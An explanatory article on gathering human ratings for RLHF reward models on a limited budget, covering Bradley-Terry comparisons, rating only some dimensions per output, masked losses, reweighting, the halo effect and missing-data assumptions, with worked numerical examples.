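# Collecting Human Feedback for Reward Models on a Small Budget: Partial Ratings, Active Questions and Comparisons

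## Reward models and the cost of human judgement

A reward model predicts how good people would find an AI system's output. Developers train it on human judgements of earlier outputs. They then use its predictions in place of further judgements while training the system, which produces far more output than anyone could read. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

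Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula written by an engineer that scores behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases where this went badly, including game-playing systems that quit early because the formula deducted points for continuing to play. Nobody has a formula for how helpful or tactful an answer is, but people can judge it. In 2011, two groups independently proposed inferring the objective from such judgements, and language-model developers adopted the idea about ten years later.

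Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence for training a language model. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote. They then fit a reward model to people's judgements of the model's own outputs, and finally use reinforcement learning to shift the model towards outputs with a high predicted reward. Because this last step can also push the model towards outputs that the reward model overrates, developers add a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model. The penalty limits the damage from a poor reward model but does not improve the reward model itself.

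*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes two other uses for them. Developers generate many outputs, rank them by predicted reward and keep the best as training data. They also generate several answers to one request and return only the highest-ranked one, which leaves the language model unchanged. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on human judgements without a separate reward model, but the problem of collecting those judgements remains.

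### From judgements to rewards

Most teams train on comparisons, in which a rater decides which of two outputs is better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, notes that scores on a fixed scale more often serve as extra information. The usual tool for turning comparisons into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a reward r and makes the chance that a rater prefers output a to output b depend only on the difference between their rewards:

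P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If r_a is 1.5 and r_b is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the chance, so comparisons can only determine the difference between rewards. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia's open dataset of rated outputs, that raters compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own hidden offset. An answer with reward 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with reward 2 on another.

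In practice r comes out of a language model. Developers take a pretrained one, remove its final layer and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

averaged over all comparisons. In the example above the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose a and 1.31 if the rater chose b. The surprising answer also pulls on the difference in rewards 2.7 times as hard. There is a lot to adjust: Liu and colleagues give 8,192 as the length of the internal representation in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the new final layer alone has a parameter for each of those numbers.

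Training on scores requires a different loss. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the raters' scores directly by minimising the squared error, and they argue that the resulting rewards are comparable across prompts.

A reward model may put the chance that a beats b at 0.5 for two reasons. Its training data may have held nothing like these two outputs, which is epistemic uncertainty that a few more answers would remove. Or raters may be evenly split, which is answer noise and would remain however many answers were collected. Stanford's course text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* separates the two by taking the total uncertainty about the next answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the true rewards were known. The difference is how much can be learned from the answer. Noise can be considerable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten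 people repeated their own comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68% of 75 cases, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer is expected to pin down an unknown quantity. It is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, E[−∂² log p(Y | θ) / ∂θ²], where Y is the answer and θ the unknown, and its inverse is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate. For a comparison under the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in rewards as the unknown, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a wins. That is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so about five of these lopsided comparisons provide as much information as one even comparison. A hundred comparisons of an evenly matched pair provide a total of 25, so no unbiased estimate of the difference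 can have a standard error below 0.2. These results assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds. If p is 0.5 because raters are clicking at random, the formula still gives 0.25, even though their answers contain no information about the rewards.

### Outputs as rows, dimensions as columns

A single reward per output hides a good deal. A rater who prefers a to b may have found it more accurate, or only more polite. Each quality on which people can judge an output is a dimension (a rubric would call it a criterion), and the judgements fit naturally into a table with one row per output and one column per dimension. Here is an invented corner of one, with scores from 0 to 4:

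| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 4 | | 3 | | |
| Output 2 | | 2 | | | 1 |
| Output 3 | | | | 4 | |
| Output 4 | 1 | | | 3 | |

Thirteen of the twenty cells are empty. A score fills one cell. A comparison constrains the difference between two cells in the same column, or between two whole rows if the rater judged overall, without filling any cells. A reward model that learns from such a table has to predict the empty cells. A person or another model also has to combine the columns into one overall reward by giving each dimension a weight.

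Wang and colleagues had every output in HelpSteer2 scored on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset holds 21,362 outputs, two for each of 10,681 prompts. Their reward model predicts all five scores. To train a language model with it, they used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence and left out the other two scores, because this combination best separated better outputs from worse ones on a benchmark. Comparisons can also be used to train a reward model for each attribute. *LexReward* (2026), a framework for legal text, trains a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each of three dimensions, then merges them into one model that scores all three.

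Datasets with complete human scores are rare. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) counts HelpSteer2 among the few good ones. In the paper's experiments with a small base model, HelpSteer2's roughly 20,000 samples produced a better reward model than 240,000 samples labelled by GPT. The comparison covers only one base model and one pair of datasets, so it is limited evidence for the value of human scores.

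### What the collector decides

A collector with a limited budget has to choose which outputs to have rated. Lambert advises taking them from the model in training or closely related models, because outputs differ between models and judgements of an unrelated model's outputs are less useful. Wang and colleagues grouped their prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, with a double share for the most complex prompts. The collector can then choose questions at random (random selection) or choose those whose answers the current model predicts will be most informative (active selection).

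HelpSteer2 used full rating, meaning every rater scored all five dimensions of every output they saw. With dimensional subsampling, raters instead score only some of the dimensions, chosen at random or by a fixed design.

Scores and comparisons overlap in practice. HelpSteer2's raters scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other, so that the gap between the scores would be meaningful. Many comparison forms ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, although developers often reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. How reliably people score or compare answers is an empirical question.

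Raters differ in expertise and in habits. Wang and colleagues dropped prompts that contained code because their raters were not programmers. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained raters make 4,200 comparisons on two tasks and allowed them to answer "neutral". Raters who chose "neutral" often on one task tended to choose it often on the other, with a correlation of 0.73, though only ten people did both tasks.

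The last choice is how many times to repeat each judgement. HelpSteer2 had at least three raters per output and added two more where the first three disagreed widely, for an average of 3.41. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five people make each comparison and averaged the three closest answers. A third opinion on an old output takes about as long as a first opinion on a new one, so each repeat leaves less time for rating new outputs.

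### What a judgement costs

Published prices for a human comparison differ by more than a factor of ten. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project with fewer than 20 trained raters, reports that each comparison costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes between ten seconds and five minutes. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it paid for, so their estimate covers only pay. They paid one to two cents for a comparison in which one AI system wrote both outputs and an AI judge picked the winner. At matched budgets, such data did at least as well as human data in their tests.

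Buying human judgements in bulk adds further expense, partly because buyers have to discard some of what they pay for. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks. He warns that buyers should expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Wang and colleagues and their vendor excluded about half of the annotations they had collected, which roughly doubled the cost of each usable score.

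Seconds are a better unit than dollars for comparing ways of asking raters for feedback, because they do not depend on the local wage. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed raters who read a query, a source document and two long outputs. Choosing the better output took 419 seconds. When raters also marked the passages they liked and disliked and ticked reasons for each, the task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, and produced about ten marked passages per pair. CH-Wang and colleagues say the increase was probably small because a rater has to read everything carefully and form a view before answering even the simplest question.

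A simple cost model captures this. Judging k dimensions of one output takes

R + kc seconds

where R is the time to read the output and c the time to judge one dimension. *Beyond Labels* (2026) offers a precedent for the straight line. In its crowdsourced experiments people picked a word out of a set, and a fixed time plus a constant amount per word fitted their response times significantly better than a logarithmic curve did. Words on a screen are not dimensions of an output, so the support is by analogy.

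Each new rater has to read the output, which adds R to the total. If one person judges accuracy and tone, and a second person later judges the remaining three dimensions, the total is 2R + 5c. A comparison also requires two readings, one for each output.

The formula ignores some differences in how long raters take. Checking accuracy may take minutes, while judging tone takes a glance, and a rater who knows they are only rating tone may skim, which would lower R. A collector can measure these differences by timing a few raters in a pilot before settling on a design.

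The running example is an invented project with 100 hours (360,000 seconds) of rater time and a large stock of outputs to judge on five dimensions. Reading an output takes R = 90 seconds, about right for an answer of a few paragraphs, and judging one dimension takes c = 15 seconds, so one reading takes as long as six judgements. The collector has to decide how many of the five dimensions to ask about each time a rater opens an output. Asking about fewer dimensions leaves time for more outputs, but each output still takes 90 seconds to read.

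## Rating a random subset of dimensions

In dimensional subsampling, raters score each output on only some of the dimensions. Every dimension still gets ratings over many outputs, so a collector can learn, for example, how accurate a system's outputs are overall without having anyone check the accuracy of each one.

Survey statisticians have long treated questionnaires this way. Gonzalez and Eltinge, in *Multiple Matrix Sampling*, review the idea for a US survey of household spending whose interview takes about 65 minutes. Interviewers would ask different households different sections of the questionnaire. A review by Cooney, Creel and colleagues distinguishes two versions. In matrix sampling, which goes back to at least 1973, every respondent gets a random sample of the questions. In a split questionnaire, the designer restricts which questions go to whom. Raghunathan and Grizzle showed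 the potential of split questionnaires in two simulation studies in 1995.

Market researchers sampled their questions to save time, but also because people skipped more of them, or picked the neutral answer, after the first few, according to *Split Questionnaire Designs for Consumer Expenditure Survey* (Raghunathan, 2010). Raters who face a dozen dimensions may well do the same.

Households in a survey answer questions about themselves, but an output has to be read and scored by someone else. Skipping some dimensions therefore saves judging time but not reading time, and the rater's habits affect every score.

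### Which cells to fill

In the simplest design, raters score each output on one randomly chosen dimension. With five dimensions, each gets scores for about a fifth of the outputs. No output has scores on two dimensions, so the data contain no direct evidence on whether accurate outputs also tend to be clear.

Balanced blocks solve this by having raters score a small group of dimensions on each output, with the groups chosen so that every pair of dimensions appears together equally often. Scoring pairs together shows how the dimensions correlate, which a model needs to fill in the missing scores. For example, five dimensions make ten pairs. Cycling through all ten, one pair per output, scores each dimension on four of every ten outputs and both dimensions of any given pair on one of every ten. Larger rubrics don't need every possible group. Seven dimensions make 35 groups of three, but seven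 well-chosen groups cover each of the 21 pairs exactly once.

A collector can also use specialists who each judge only one dimension. A chemist could check accuracy while an editor judges clarity, and each would have only one set of instructions to learn. But if only one person judges tone, the data can't show whether high scores come from a lenient rater or good outputs. Having two or more people rate each dimension, with some outputs in common, will at least show how far they differ. Sending every output to all the specialists gives a complete set of ratings, but each specialist then has to read every output. In the running example, this takes 525 seconds per output, compared with 165 seconds for one person who judges all five dimensions.

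### Training on a table with empty cells

A reward model can learn from an incomplete table if its training loss ignores the empty cells. For scores, this masked loss is

loss = (1/n) × Σ (score_ij − prediction_ij)²

where i is the output, j is the dimension, and the sum runs over the n filled cells only. For comparisons on single dimensions, the term inside the sum is −log P(winner beats loser) for the dimension in question.

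The invented table in the previous section has seven filled cells, so its loss has seven terms. If the model predicts 3 for the accuracy of Output 1, where the rater gave 4, that cell adds 1 to the sum. The model's prediction for the completeness of Output 1 adds nothing, because that cell is blank. If the blanks were filled with zeros, a prediction of 3 there would add 9, and training would wrongly teach the model to predict very low scores wherever a rating was missing.

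The filled cells represent the whole table fairly if the collector asked about every cell with the same probability. Suppose half of 1,000 outputs are long, with an average accuracy of 2, and half are short, with an average of 3, so the true average is 2.5. A collector who worries about long outputs asks for accuracy ratings on 80% of them but only 20% of the short ones. This gives 400 ratings averaging 2 and 100 averaging 3, for an unweighted average of 2.2. The collector can correct this by weighting each rating by 1 divided by its probability of selection. Each long output then counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each short one 1/0.2 = 5 times, so each group has a total weight of 500 and the weighted average is 2.5.

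The same correction applies to the masked loss, where each term is multiplied by one over the probability of asking about that cell. A reward model that could fit the true scores perfectly would not need the correction, because unequal sampling would only make its estimates less certain where ratings are sparse. Real models cannot fit the scores perfectly, so without the correction they will fit best where ratings are plentiful. Unequal sampling between columns also matters when the columns share parameters. If raters judge tone six times as often as accuracy, errors on tone have six times the influence on the shared layers.

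Reweighting counts a rating with a 5% chance of selection twenty times, so a single careless answer can badly distort the results. It also requires the collector to know the selection probabilities, none of which may be zero. When raters skip a dimension because it is hard to judge, the probability is unknown and may depend on the missing score. It is safer for the collector to assign the dimensions and record the probabilities.

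### How many dimensions to ask about

In the running example, with R = 90 and c = 15, rating every dimension takes 165 seconds per output, so the budget covers about 2,182 outputs and 10,909 ratings. Rating one dimension takes 105 seconds per output, so the same budget covers about 3,429 outputs with one rating each. This is 57% more outputs but 69% fewer ratings.

Which is better depends on how much a second rating of the same output adds to the first. A simple case shows this. Suppose the collector wants to estimate the average quality of all outputs, with k dimensions counting equally. Ratings on every dimension have the same variance σ², and any two dimensions of one output have correlation ρ. The mean of all k ratings of one output has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With a total time of T, the variance of the estimate is

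full rating: (σ²/T) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)(R + kc)/k

one dimension each: (σ²/T) × (R + c)

provided that, in the second case, each dimension gets the same number of outputs. Full rating therefore has the lower variance when

(1 + (k − 1)ρ)(R + kc)/k < R + c

which simplifies to ρ < R/(R + kc). The right-hand side is the fraction of a full rating that goes on reading. Here it is 90/165, or about 0.55. If ratings of the same output correlate less than that, asking all five questions gives a more precise estimate than asking only one.

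Slow judgements reverse the conclusion. If each dimension takes 300 seconds to check, reading takes only 90 of the 1,590 seconds in a full rating, and the break-even correlation drops to about 0.06. The same budget is enough to collect 226 full ratings or 923 single ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the full ratings estimate the average about as precisely as 377 independent ratings would, so single questions are much better.

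Raters can also judge two, three or four dimensions per output. If they judge m dimensions per output in balanced blocks, the same calculation with m in place of k gives the variance. The variance is lowest near m = √(R(1 − ρ)/(cρ)). The table uses the original 15 seconds per judgement, and its last three columns give the number of independent ratings that would estimate the average as well as each design does.

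| Dimensions per output | Outputs | Ratings | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,429 | 3,429 | 3,429 | 3,429 | 3,429 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,333 |
| 3 | 2,667 | 8,000 | 5,714 | 4,000 | 3,077 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 9,600 | 6,000 | 3,840 | 2,824 |
| 5 | 2,182 | 10,909 | 6,061 | 3,636 | 2,597 |

At a correlation of 0.5, rating two or three dimensions beats rating all of them by only 10% and rating one by only 17%. Rating a single dimension is best only when the correlation exceeds 0.75. A collector who doesn't know the correlation would do reasonably well with two or three dimensions, which also allows pairs of dimensions to be rated together.

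This simple case only estimates one average over all outputs, while a reward model has to predict the quality of individual outputs, including new ones. A wider range of outputs may help with that more than the formula implies. But someone who wants to pick the best of ten particular outputs needs to know about every dimension of each, so one rating per output won't be enough unless a model can predict the missing ratings. The calculation also treats outputs as free and ignores differences in leniency between raters.

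Real dimensions also aren't all equally correlated. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. Once a rater has judged an output's helpfulness, a correctness rating adds little information and a verbosity rating adds much more, though the verbosity rating is only useful if verbosity matters.

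### Incomplete ratings in practice

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked raters about one rule at a time to train Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue system. They wrote 23 rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice, and kept each one short enough for a rater to understand on its own. A rater saw one rule, tried to get the system to break it in conversation, and recorded whether it had. Their reward model for rules takes the dialogue and the text of a rule as input and predicts the probability of a violation. Each judgement is one training example, so missing ratings are left out of the calculation.

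To find out whether specific rules helped, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 dialogues. In about half of them, raters tried to get the model to break a specific rule, and in the rest they probed for anything harmful. Two raters then judged each dialogue on each rule, but any one rater judged at most five rules per dialogue, to avoid fatigue. Raters agreed more about whether a dialogue broke any of the specific rules than about whether it was harmful in general. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one.

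A reward model that took the rule as an input also predicted violations better than a model that learned only whether a dialogue broke any rule. The probability that it ranked a random violating dialogue above a random non-violating one (the AUC) was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the general model. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. This supports asking separate questions but is little evidence for leaving some of them out, because both models learned from dialogues that raters had judged on every rule. The models also had different output layers, and the test set contained only about 160 dialogues.

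During Sparrow's normal data collection, Glaese and colleagues gathered less data on rules about sensitive subjects to protect raters. Training made Sparrow harder to provoke into breaking most rules, but not those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. All five had less data, which Glaese and colleagues list among the likely reasons. A general question about harm was still useful for finding gaps in the rules, because at least 19 of 566 dialogues that probed for harm in general turned up a kind of harm that no specific rule covered.

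*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) replaced the human rater with an AI judge. For each comparison, the judge chose the less harmful of two outputs according to one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. The researchers produced 182,831 comparisons this way and trained a reward model on the judge's probabilities. Since the reward model did not get the principle as an input, it learned something like an average over all 16. The researchers report "notably more robust" behaviour than with a single principle, but this is their impression and they give no figures. They also say that many of the principles are quite similar, so judgements on them should correlate strongly. Asking only one question per output works best when judgements are strongly correlated.

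A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), kept the random draw. It suggested that averaging the judge's answers over all principles might produce better data, but left this for later because of the compute required.

HelpSteer2 instead collected a rating for every output on every dimension, which makes it possible to calculate the correlations above and see which dimensions were worth rating. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 and varied little, so most coherence ratings were predictable. Raters also agreed much less on coherence than on helpfulness, with a weighted kappa (another measure of agreement, with a maximum of 1) of 0.43 against 0.79 in the final dataset. A collector who already knew this could have asked about coherence for only a fraction of the outputs and used the time for other questions.

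Incomplete tables also arise when developers merge datasets. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model called ArmoRM on 19 dimensions from eight datasets. An output from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, has scores on only five of them. Based on the paper's rounded dataset sizes, only about 17% of the merged table is filled. The developers converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a masked loss. They kept similar dimensions separate, such as correctness in one dataset and truthfulness in another, because the judges had followed different instructions.

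These gaps are far from random. Nobody scored the code examples for safety, so the probability of asking was zero and reweighting can't correct for it. The safety column has to generalise from other kinds of output. ArmoRM's training also kept the language model frozen and fitted only a final linear layer, so the masked loss splits into 19 separate regressions that share no information. Even so, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, while the Bradley-Terry reward model that supplied its frozen layers scored 83.6. Some of the gain may come from a further component that Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained on comparisons to weight the dimensions, rather than from the incomplete scores.

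### Whether more dimensions help

All of this assumes that judgements on separate dimensions are worth having. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with about 5,000 AI-generated images. Nine people had scored their satisfaction with each image from 1 to 4, and the reward models had to predict the average score. One model predicted it directly, while others first predicted up to twelve attributes and then combined them with a linear formula. Eight of the attributes described the image, such as whether it was distorted or funny, and four described how well it matched the prompt.

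The direct model predicted people's scores better than the models with attributes. Its advantage was larger for a fixed budget, assuming every label costs the same, because twelve extra labels per image leave money for far fewer images. However, AI models supplied the attribute labels, which may have been poor. The difference also nearly vanished when people compared new images chosen by the two kinds of model. They preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of cases and the attribute model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest.

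Collins and colleagues then ran a second experiment in which they knew which attributes mattered, because they defined a good image by a decision tree with three attributes: photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three attributes beat the direct model. Adding the remaining attributes made little difference, while a model that had only irrelevant attributes did much worse. The target was artificial, but the result suggests that choosing the right attributes matters more than having many of them.

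Their timings also contradict the assumption that all questions take the same time. People took 52.7 seconds on average to compare two images overall, 56.1 seconds to compare them for distortion, and 12.8 seconds to compare them for funniness. All eight image attributes together took 186 seconds, 3.5 times as long as the overall question. The funniness question was quick to answer but useless, since people were unsure 98.6% of the time.

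The reverse question is whether a collector who buys full ratings should also buy some cheap overall scores. Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, assume that the overall score is a weighted average of K dimensions plus noise, and that the aim is to predict every dimension. They show that with known weights, overall scores are worth buying only if

λ = (cost of a full rating / cost of an overall score) × (noise variance of a dimension score / noise variance of an overall score) × (sum of squared weights)

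is greater than K. In the running example, with equal weights, equal noise and 105 seconds for an overall score, λ is 165/105 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.31. The threshold is 5, so overall scores are nowhere near worthwhile. Even if they were free, they could reduce the cost of reaching a given accuracy by at most 1/K, or 20% here, because one number says nothing about how the dimensions differ from each other.

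If the weights are unknown, they must also be estimated from the data, which raises the threshold to dK/(d − K + 1), where d is the number of features the model uses to predict. For K = 5, the threshold is 6.25 with 20 features and barely above 5 with thousands, as in a large language model. Xu and colleagues proved this for linear models and tested it only on synthetic data.

Their conclusion seems to conflict with the image study's because the two studies had different goals. Collins and colleagues wanted to predict one overall score, and it is hard to do better than asking raters for that score directly. Xu and colleagues wanted every column, which a collector needs in order to change the weights later or find out why a reward model scores an output highly.

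### The halo effect

A rater who likes an output tends to give it high scores on every dimension. Edward Thorndike described this in 1920, and psychologists call it the halo effect. This is a reason to ask each rater about only one dimension, because if one impression determines all five scores, the last four take a minute to collect and add almost no information.

In an extreme example from *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored ten products on nine dimensions. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of scores move together, was 0.98 out of a possible 1. If the dimensions vary about equally, that corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.84, and the nine scores estimate a product's overall quality about as well as 1.2 independent ones. The paper attributes this to the overall impression from the product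 demonstrations, and recommends scoring the dimensions in separate sessions or using specialists for each. That may well be right, but with ten products, it is also possible that the better companies' products were better in every respect.

Halo is difficult to separate from real correlation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between the scores that human raters gave to different traits of an essay. Much of that correlation is real, since good writers tend to be good at several things. The audit used a statistical model to remove the real part, which left correlations of 0.00 to 0.26. When it fitted the same kind of model to human raters and AI judges together, the remaining correlations for the same human raters rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. The audit concludes that halo figures from different studies are not comparable.

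A collector with several raters per output can check for halo more directly by comparing the correlation between accuracy and tone when one person gave both scores with the correlation when different people gave them. Real differences between outputs contribute to both correlations, but one person's overall impression contributes only to the first. If the covariance is 0.6 within raters and 0.4 across them, a third of the within-rater covariance comes from the rater. HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness is worth checking this way because the same people gave both scores. Wang and colleagues attribute that correlation to the outputs, arguing that correctness matters more to helpfulness now that nearly all outputs are coherent.

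Asking about a single dimension doesn't entirely remove the halo effect. The rater still reads the whole output, so an irritating tone can still lower the accuracy score, and a rater with only one question might use it to express a general dislike. But single questions stop one person's impression from affecting a whole row, so the errors no longer look like a real connection between dimensions. Getting that benefit with complete rows takes 525 seconds per output instead of 165. Subsampling provides it without the extra reading, but leaves some cells empty.

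AI judges are already commonly asked about each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a framework for scoring outputs with rubrics, make a separate call to the judge for every criterion to reduce halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements in its main runs for the same reason. Repeated reading is less of an obstacle for AI judges than for people, because a computer can store its processing of the shared text and reuse it for the next criterion. One of the methods in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) uses fewer calls by requesting all scores at once and instructing the judge to keep them independent.

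Rao and Callison-Burch also built a set of 100 test conversations designed so that the dimensions conflict, for example an answer that reads naturally but gets the facts wrong. A judge that relies on a general impression will get these wrong. Mixing a few such conversations into human raters' ordinary work would test the raters in the same way, and each would take about two minutes to rate.

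## When missing ratings can be inferred

Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) note in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* that researchers can estimate the average answer to a survey question from the answers they have, but must fill in the missing ones before making decisions about individual people.

A developer who has to choose between particular outputs needs to estimate their missing ratings. Evidence for a missing accuracy score, for example, can come from the output's other ratings, its text, or both.

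A reward model has to predict ratings from the text alone, for outputs that nobody has rated. Rating each output on only one dimension can be enough to train it, because accuracy ratings are just as useful for learning to predict accuracy when the same outputs have no tone ratings. But each dimension needs ratings across every kind of output the model will later score.

Measuring how two dimensions vary together, such as whether accurate outputs also tend to be tactful, requires ratings of both dimensions on the same outputs, but only for a sample of them.

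A dataset that works for one of these three goals can be useless for another, even though all three could be called recovering the missing ratings. One rating per output may be enough to train a decent reward model, but it doesn't show how ratings of the same output are related, and the only way to fill in the rest of a row is to predict it from the text.

### Why a rating is missing

Why ratings are missing matters as much as how many are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Statisticians now sort these processes into three kinds.

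Ratings are missing completely at random if the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on any score, as when the collector rolls a die to pick which dimension to ask about. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on recorded scores. For example, a collector might ask about accuracy only when an output has scored 2 or less for completeness. Ratings are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing score itself, even after accounting for the recorded scores. This happens when raters leave accuracy blank because a claim looks wrong and would take an hour to check.

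Let Y be the complete table of scores and M the pattern of filled and empty cells. Scores are missing completely at random if P(M | Y) is the same for every possible Y. They are missing at random if P(M | Y) is the same for every Y with the same scores in the filled cells. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) found that researchers disagree about whether this must hold only for the pattern that actually occurred, as in Rubin's definition, or for every pattern that could have occurred. The first version is weaker, but it is enough for comparing how well different parameter values explain the data. Claims about repeated use, such as that a confidence interval covers the truth 95% of the time, need a stronger assumption. For the usual likelihood methods, the second version is enough.

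Active selection creates gaps that depend on earlier answers, so they are not missing completely at random. They are still missing at random if the collector chooses each question using only recorded answers, the text of the outputs and chance. The probability of the whole record is then a product over questions:

P(record | θ) = Π P(question t | record before t) × P(answer t | question t, θ)

Here θ stands for the unknowns, such as the parameters of the reward model. The first factor does not contain θ, so it multiplies the likelihood by a constant and does not change which θ fits best. Statisticians call such selection ignorable. The general definition of missing at random covers cases where the gaps in one row depend on answers in another, but Seaman and colleagues point out that a simplified definition, which treats every unit separately, does not.

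The likelihood has to include all the data the collector used to choose the questions. Suppose raters judge 1,000 outputs for completeness and find that half are complete. Accuracy is 80% among the complete outputs and 40% among the incomplete ones, so the true overall accuracy is 60%. The collector expects to learn more from the incomplete outputs, and so asks about the accuracy of all 500 of them but only 100 of the complete ones. Raters find 200 + 80 = 280 accurate outputs out of 600, or 47%. A likelihood that includes both kinds of rating estimates the two accuracy rates separately and weights them equally, since half the outputs are complete, which gives 60%. If the analyst leaves out the completeness ratings, the accuracy ratings are no longer missing at random, and the best estimate is 47%.

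Reward models trained with the masked loss also face this risk. That loss includes both columns but treats their errors as unrelated. The model will underestimate accuracy if incomplete outputs are less accurate in ways it can't detect from the text. Reweighting corrects this underestimate.

Even an ignorable selection rule can bias an average in small samples. Suppose half of a system's outputs are good, scored 1, and half are bad, scored 0. A collector rates one output, stops if it is bad, and rates a second if it is good. The average rating is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. Its expected value is 0.375, although the true average is 0.5, because the collector takes a second rating only when it could lower the average. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that the sample mean is biased downwards whenever the selection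 rule meets two natural conditions.

Maximum likelihood does not remove the bias, because in this example the best-fitting value is the sample average. The bias shrinks as data accumulate. According to *Online Debiasing for Adaptively Collected High-dimensional Data* (2019), least-squares estimates from adaptive data approach the truth under fairly weak conditions but are biased in general. In a simulation with 950 adaptively chosen samples, *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023) found an average error of −0.07 standard errors. This is small, but the errors did not follow the normal distribution that standard confidence intervals assume. A simple precaution is to choose perhaps one question in ten at random and report averages from those answers only.

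Raters who skip hard questions cause a worse problem. Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs are accurate. Raters judge 90% of the accurate outputs but only half of the inaccurate ones, because doubtful claims take longer to check. The table then holds 540 good ratings, 200 bad ratings and 260 blanks, and accuracy appears to be 73%. The table would look the same if accuracy really were 73% and raters had skipped 26% of outputs at random, so no analysis of the table can distinguish the two cases. Without further assumptions, accuracy could be anywhere from 54%, if all the skipped outputs are inaccurate, to 80%, if they are all accurate.

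The solution is to get some of the missing ratings. If the collector sends 50 randomly chosen blanks to someone who will check them properly, about 23% should be accurate. The estimate becomes 0.54 + 0.26 × 0.23 = 0.60, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A "can't tell" button on the form makes this easier, because it separates the questions that raters skipped from those they never saw.

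Some skipped questions don't need this treatment. If raters skip the accuracy question only because an output is long, the ratings are missing at random in any analysis that includes length, which the collector knows.

### Dimensions that nobody rated together

Suppose half of a system's outputs are accurate and half are tactful, and raters judge each output on only one of these dimensions. The following two systems would produce the same data:

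| | Accurate and tactful | Only accurate | Only tactful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| System 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If a developer generates ten outputs and keeps the best, it will be both accurate and tactful 99.9% of the time with System 1 and never with System 2. Even a million more ratings of the same kind won't help. If a share p of outputs is good on one dimension and a share q is good on another, the share that is good on both lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, that is between 50% and 70%.

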